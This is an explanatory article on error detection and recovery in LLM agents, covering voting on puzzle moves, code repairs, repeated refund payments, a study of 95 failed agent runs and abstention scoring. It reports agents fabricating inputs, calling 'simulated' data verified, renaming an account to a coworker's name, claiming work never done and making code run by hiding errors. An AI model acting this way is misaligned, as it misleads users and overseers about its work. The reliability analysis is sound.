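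Discarding malformed replies helped with these harder moves. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for shorter ones. Meyerson and colleagues also compared discarding badly formatted replies with using a program that tried to extract an answer from them. With the program, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than would be expected if errors were independent. Discarding reduced the number of these moves. Bad formatting was a useful sign that the reasoning had also gone wrong, and repairing the replies removed that sign.

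The result concerns only execution, because the prompt supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program could make the same million moves with very little computation. They chose the puzzle as a test bed, and they say the method can be used elsewhere only if, at every step, the model is likely to produce a right answer and no wrong answer is more likely than the right one.

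### When the wrong answer wins the vote

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, studied a puzzle that does not meet this condition. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two groups of n pieces along a row by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They again gave the models the strategy. The models were almost always right on most moves, but with 12 or more pieces a side, OpenAI's older o4-mini got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time.

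More votes make the result worse when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and a single wrong answer has the other 60%, the formula gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning by three votes and less than a 2% chance of winning by ten. A method that got through a million moves in one puzzle could therefore fail within 200 moves in another.

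Pushkin and Abbé's remedy starts when the first votes disagree. The model then predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, so that a bad move has a chance to cause a visible contradiction, and the software counts votes across these overlapping predictions. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle with up to 13 pieces a side (195 moves), while working one move at a time failed beyond 11 pieces a side. But if the model makes the same wrong move in every first vote, the extra check never starts.

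The difficult moves largely differed between models. Votes from several models should therefore share fewer errors than repeated votes from one model, though models that learned the same misconception from similar training text would still make the same error.

### Repairs that remove only the message

A model that writes code can often use an error message to repair it, but Amonkar and colleagues found that this does not fix wrong plans, because a wrong plan produces no error message. They add that checking whether a plan is correct takes far more resources in practice than checking whether there is one.

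A repair can also remove an error message without fixing the error. Suppose the refund program rejects negative delays with the message "−1,235 minutes is not a valid delay". The right repair is to add 1,440 minutes, the length of a day, when the date changes, but a model might just drop the minus sign. The program then runs and even grants this passenger the refund, since 1,235 is more than 180.

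The next passenger's flight is scheduled for 22:40 and leaves at 00:10, only 90 minutes late. The repaired program computes a delay of 1,350 minutes and pays out. The repair has turned a signalled error into a silent one, and a developer who checked only whether the program ran would have accepted it. A test with this flight would expose the fault.

Further rounds of repair can make this more likely, because each round favors programs that run. That may be why accuracy fell in Ni and colleagues' third round of repairs.

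### Actions that a restart can't undo

Trying again is riskier when a system acts on the outside world. Suppose an agent orders a €250 refund for a passenger. The bank pays it, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent cannot distinguish this from a payment that never happened. If it orders the refund again, the passenger receives €500.

Conventional software guards against this with an idempotency key, a unique code sent with each request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the bank recognises it as a repeat and doesn't pay again. Wang and colleagues explain in their study of failed agent runs how agents can defeat this protection. The model writes the request afresh each time, so the second version may differ in content or format and may not match a key computed from the original. A key based on the booking number would still match, as long as ordinary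 software attaches it.

Restoring a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's state, can also lead the agent to repeat a payment. If the copy predates the payment, the agent's records no longer show that it paid, even though the money has left the airline's account. Wang and colleagues cite work on current frameworks in which restored agents can repeat payments this way. Before acting again, the system should check with the bank which payments have already gone through.

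Other side effects outlast a restart. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would let it start again, but the account would keep the wrong name until somebody changed it back.

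Avoiding such actions is better than cleaning up after them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, instructs them to prefer reversible actions, such as archiving old emails instead of deleting them. For irreversible steps, it suggests measures such as backing up data, doing a trial run first and keeping a clear record of what the model did.

### What happened in 95 failed runs

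Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from two public collections, most of them by teams of agents answering questions. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure.

| Earliest fault | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 | 42% |
| Fabricated fact, result or input | 25 | 26% |
| Misread or dropped observation | 10 | 11% |
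| Poor coordination between agents | 8 | 8% |
| Fault at an interface with a tool | 7 | 7% |
| Defective instructions | 4 | 4% |
| Fault in an outside system | 1 | 1% |

Most of the wrong decisions are probably planning errors, and most of the fabrications are hallucinations. In one kind of fabrication, an agent passed a tool placeholder text instead of a real access key, and the tool reported success.

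In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of these. In 41 runs no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified.

The agent responded in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again. No response fully removed the wrong state, and only 4 removed part of it. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same loop came back in a slightly different form.

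Restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated the fault. An independent checker that read the neglected evidence could have caught the fault in 74% of runs. In 20 runs, most of which began with a fabrication, the most direct remedy was to track the source of each stored fact and reject any claim without one.

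These judgements, like the study's figures on timing, come from a language model, Claude. Wang and colleagues would not be surprised if a human check changed some of the fault-type labels. They also didn't rerun any agent with a remedy in place, so the figures for what would have helped are estimates.

No response in the sample fully worked, partly because the sample contains only failed runs. If an agent had recovered completely, its run would probably have succeeded and been left out. The agents did recover from some errors. In 11 runs, people blamed an earlier step than Claude did, and in most of these the agents had already repaired that step before a different fault caused the failure. Almost none of the runs interacted with an outside system, so they are not enough to estimate how often retries repeat a payment.

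### When to decline to answer

A system that failed because it lacked a fact needs to look it up, since retrying or restoring an earlier checkpoint won't supply it. If the search finds nothing, the model has to guess or decline. Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary scoring still rewards guessing then. They also note that search may not help with miscalculations, such as miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK.

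They propose a scoring rule that makes declining the better choice below a stated level of confidence, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Since t is less than 1, the denominator is positive, and the score is above 0 only when p is greater than t. A model should therefore answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold. For a model that is 80% sure, the rule works out like this:

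| Threshold, t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | "I don't know" |

(Kalai and colleagues give the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but their own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.)

Some human exams have worked this way, including older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the threshold in the instructions and to add the rule to the popular tests that developers already compete on. If the prompt doesn't state the penalty, its size could determine whether a cautious model or a bold one scores higher, though neither model was told what it was.

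Under the same formula, a model can also lose points by abstaining too often. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer to each of 1,000 questions and is right 900 times. Declining every question scores 0 at any threshold. Answering every question scores 900 − 100 = 800 points with a threshold of 0.5, but 900 − 900 = 0 points with a threshold of 0.9, where the model loses nothing by declining. The loss from abstaining therefore depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

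If an airline had its staff review every answer that Automated Reasoning checks didn't approve, they would have to review about 85 of every 100 correct answers, based on the rate in An and colleagues' test.

The rule is also only as reliable as the model's confidence. If a model is 95% sure of the made-up 5-hour limit, it should answer at every threshold in the table. The penalty discourages bluffing, but it can't prevent an error when the model gives no internal or external sign of being wrong.

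Handing a case to a person also has limits. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions can train them to approve everything automatically. A person is most useful when they have something the system lacks, such as the authority to change the 4-hour rule or access to the gate's departure records. They also need to see the clock times, the rule the system applied and the check that failed, because if they are told only "please review", they have to work out the problem themselves.

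### Reporting what happened

A bare apology that the assistant couldn't answer can cover several different situations, and the passenger needs to know which one applies.

| What happened | What the assistant should report | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has no source for the airline's limit | It doesn't know the limit | Find the current conditions |
| The calculator stopped with an error | The calculation failed, and why | Correct the input or try again |
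| The assistant never called the calculator | It did not run the calculation, and any figure it gives is an estimate | Run the calculation |

Mixing these up causes trouble even when the assistant admits that something went wrong. If it reports that a calculation failed when it never started one, somebody may waste an afternoon looking for a fault in a working calculator. If the calculator failed but the assistant says it doesn't know the limit, the passenger will look for a document that the assistant already has.

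OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* instructs a model to say explicitly when it can't fulfil an instruction, and then to follow the remaining instructions or decline if there is no way to proceed. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to the document added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

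The 2025 version also lists "execution errors" among its main risks, but it uses the term for both wrong medication dosages and inaccurate information about a person. The term may be enough for a list of risks, but it is too broad for choosing a response. If a system has invented a claim about someone, which is a hallucination, it should look for a source. If it has made a slip in calculating a dose, it should redo the calculation.

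OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as partly a target and does not claim that the company's models already follow it perfectly. Agents that report work they never did are a reason to take that caution seriously. A safer design has ordinary software write the status line from the record of the run, so that "calculation complete" can appear only if the calculator returned a result.

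The surrounding software must also report failures accurately. Wang and colleagues found that the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs of one agent system. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. They found this by searching the text of the records, so it doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. The program had received an explicit error message and should have printed that the run had stopped without an answer.
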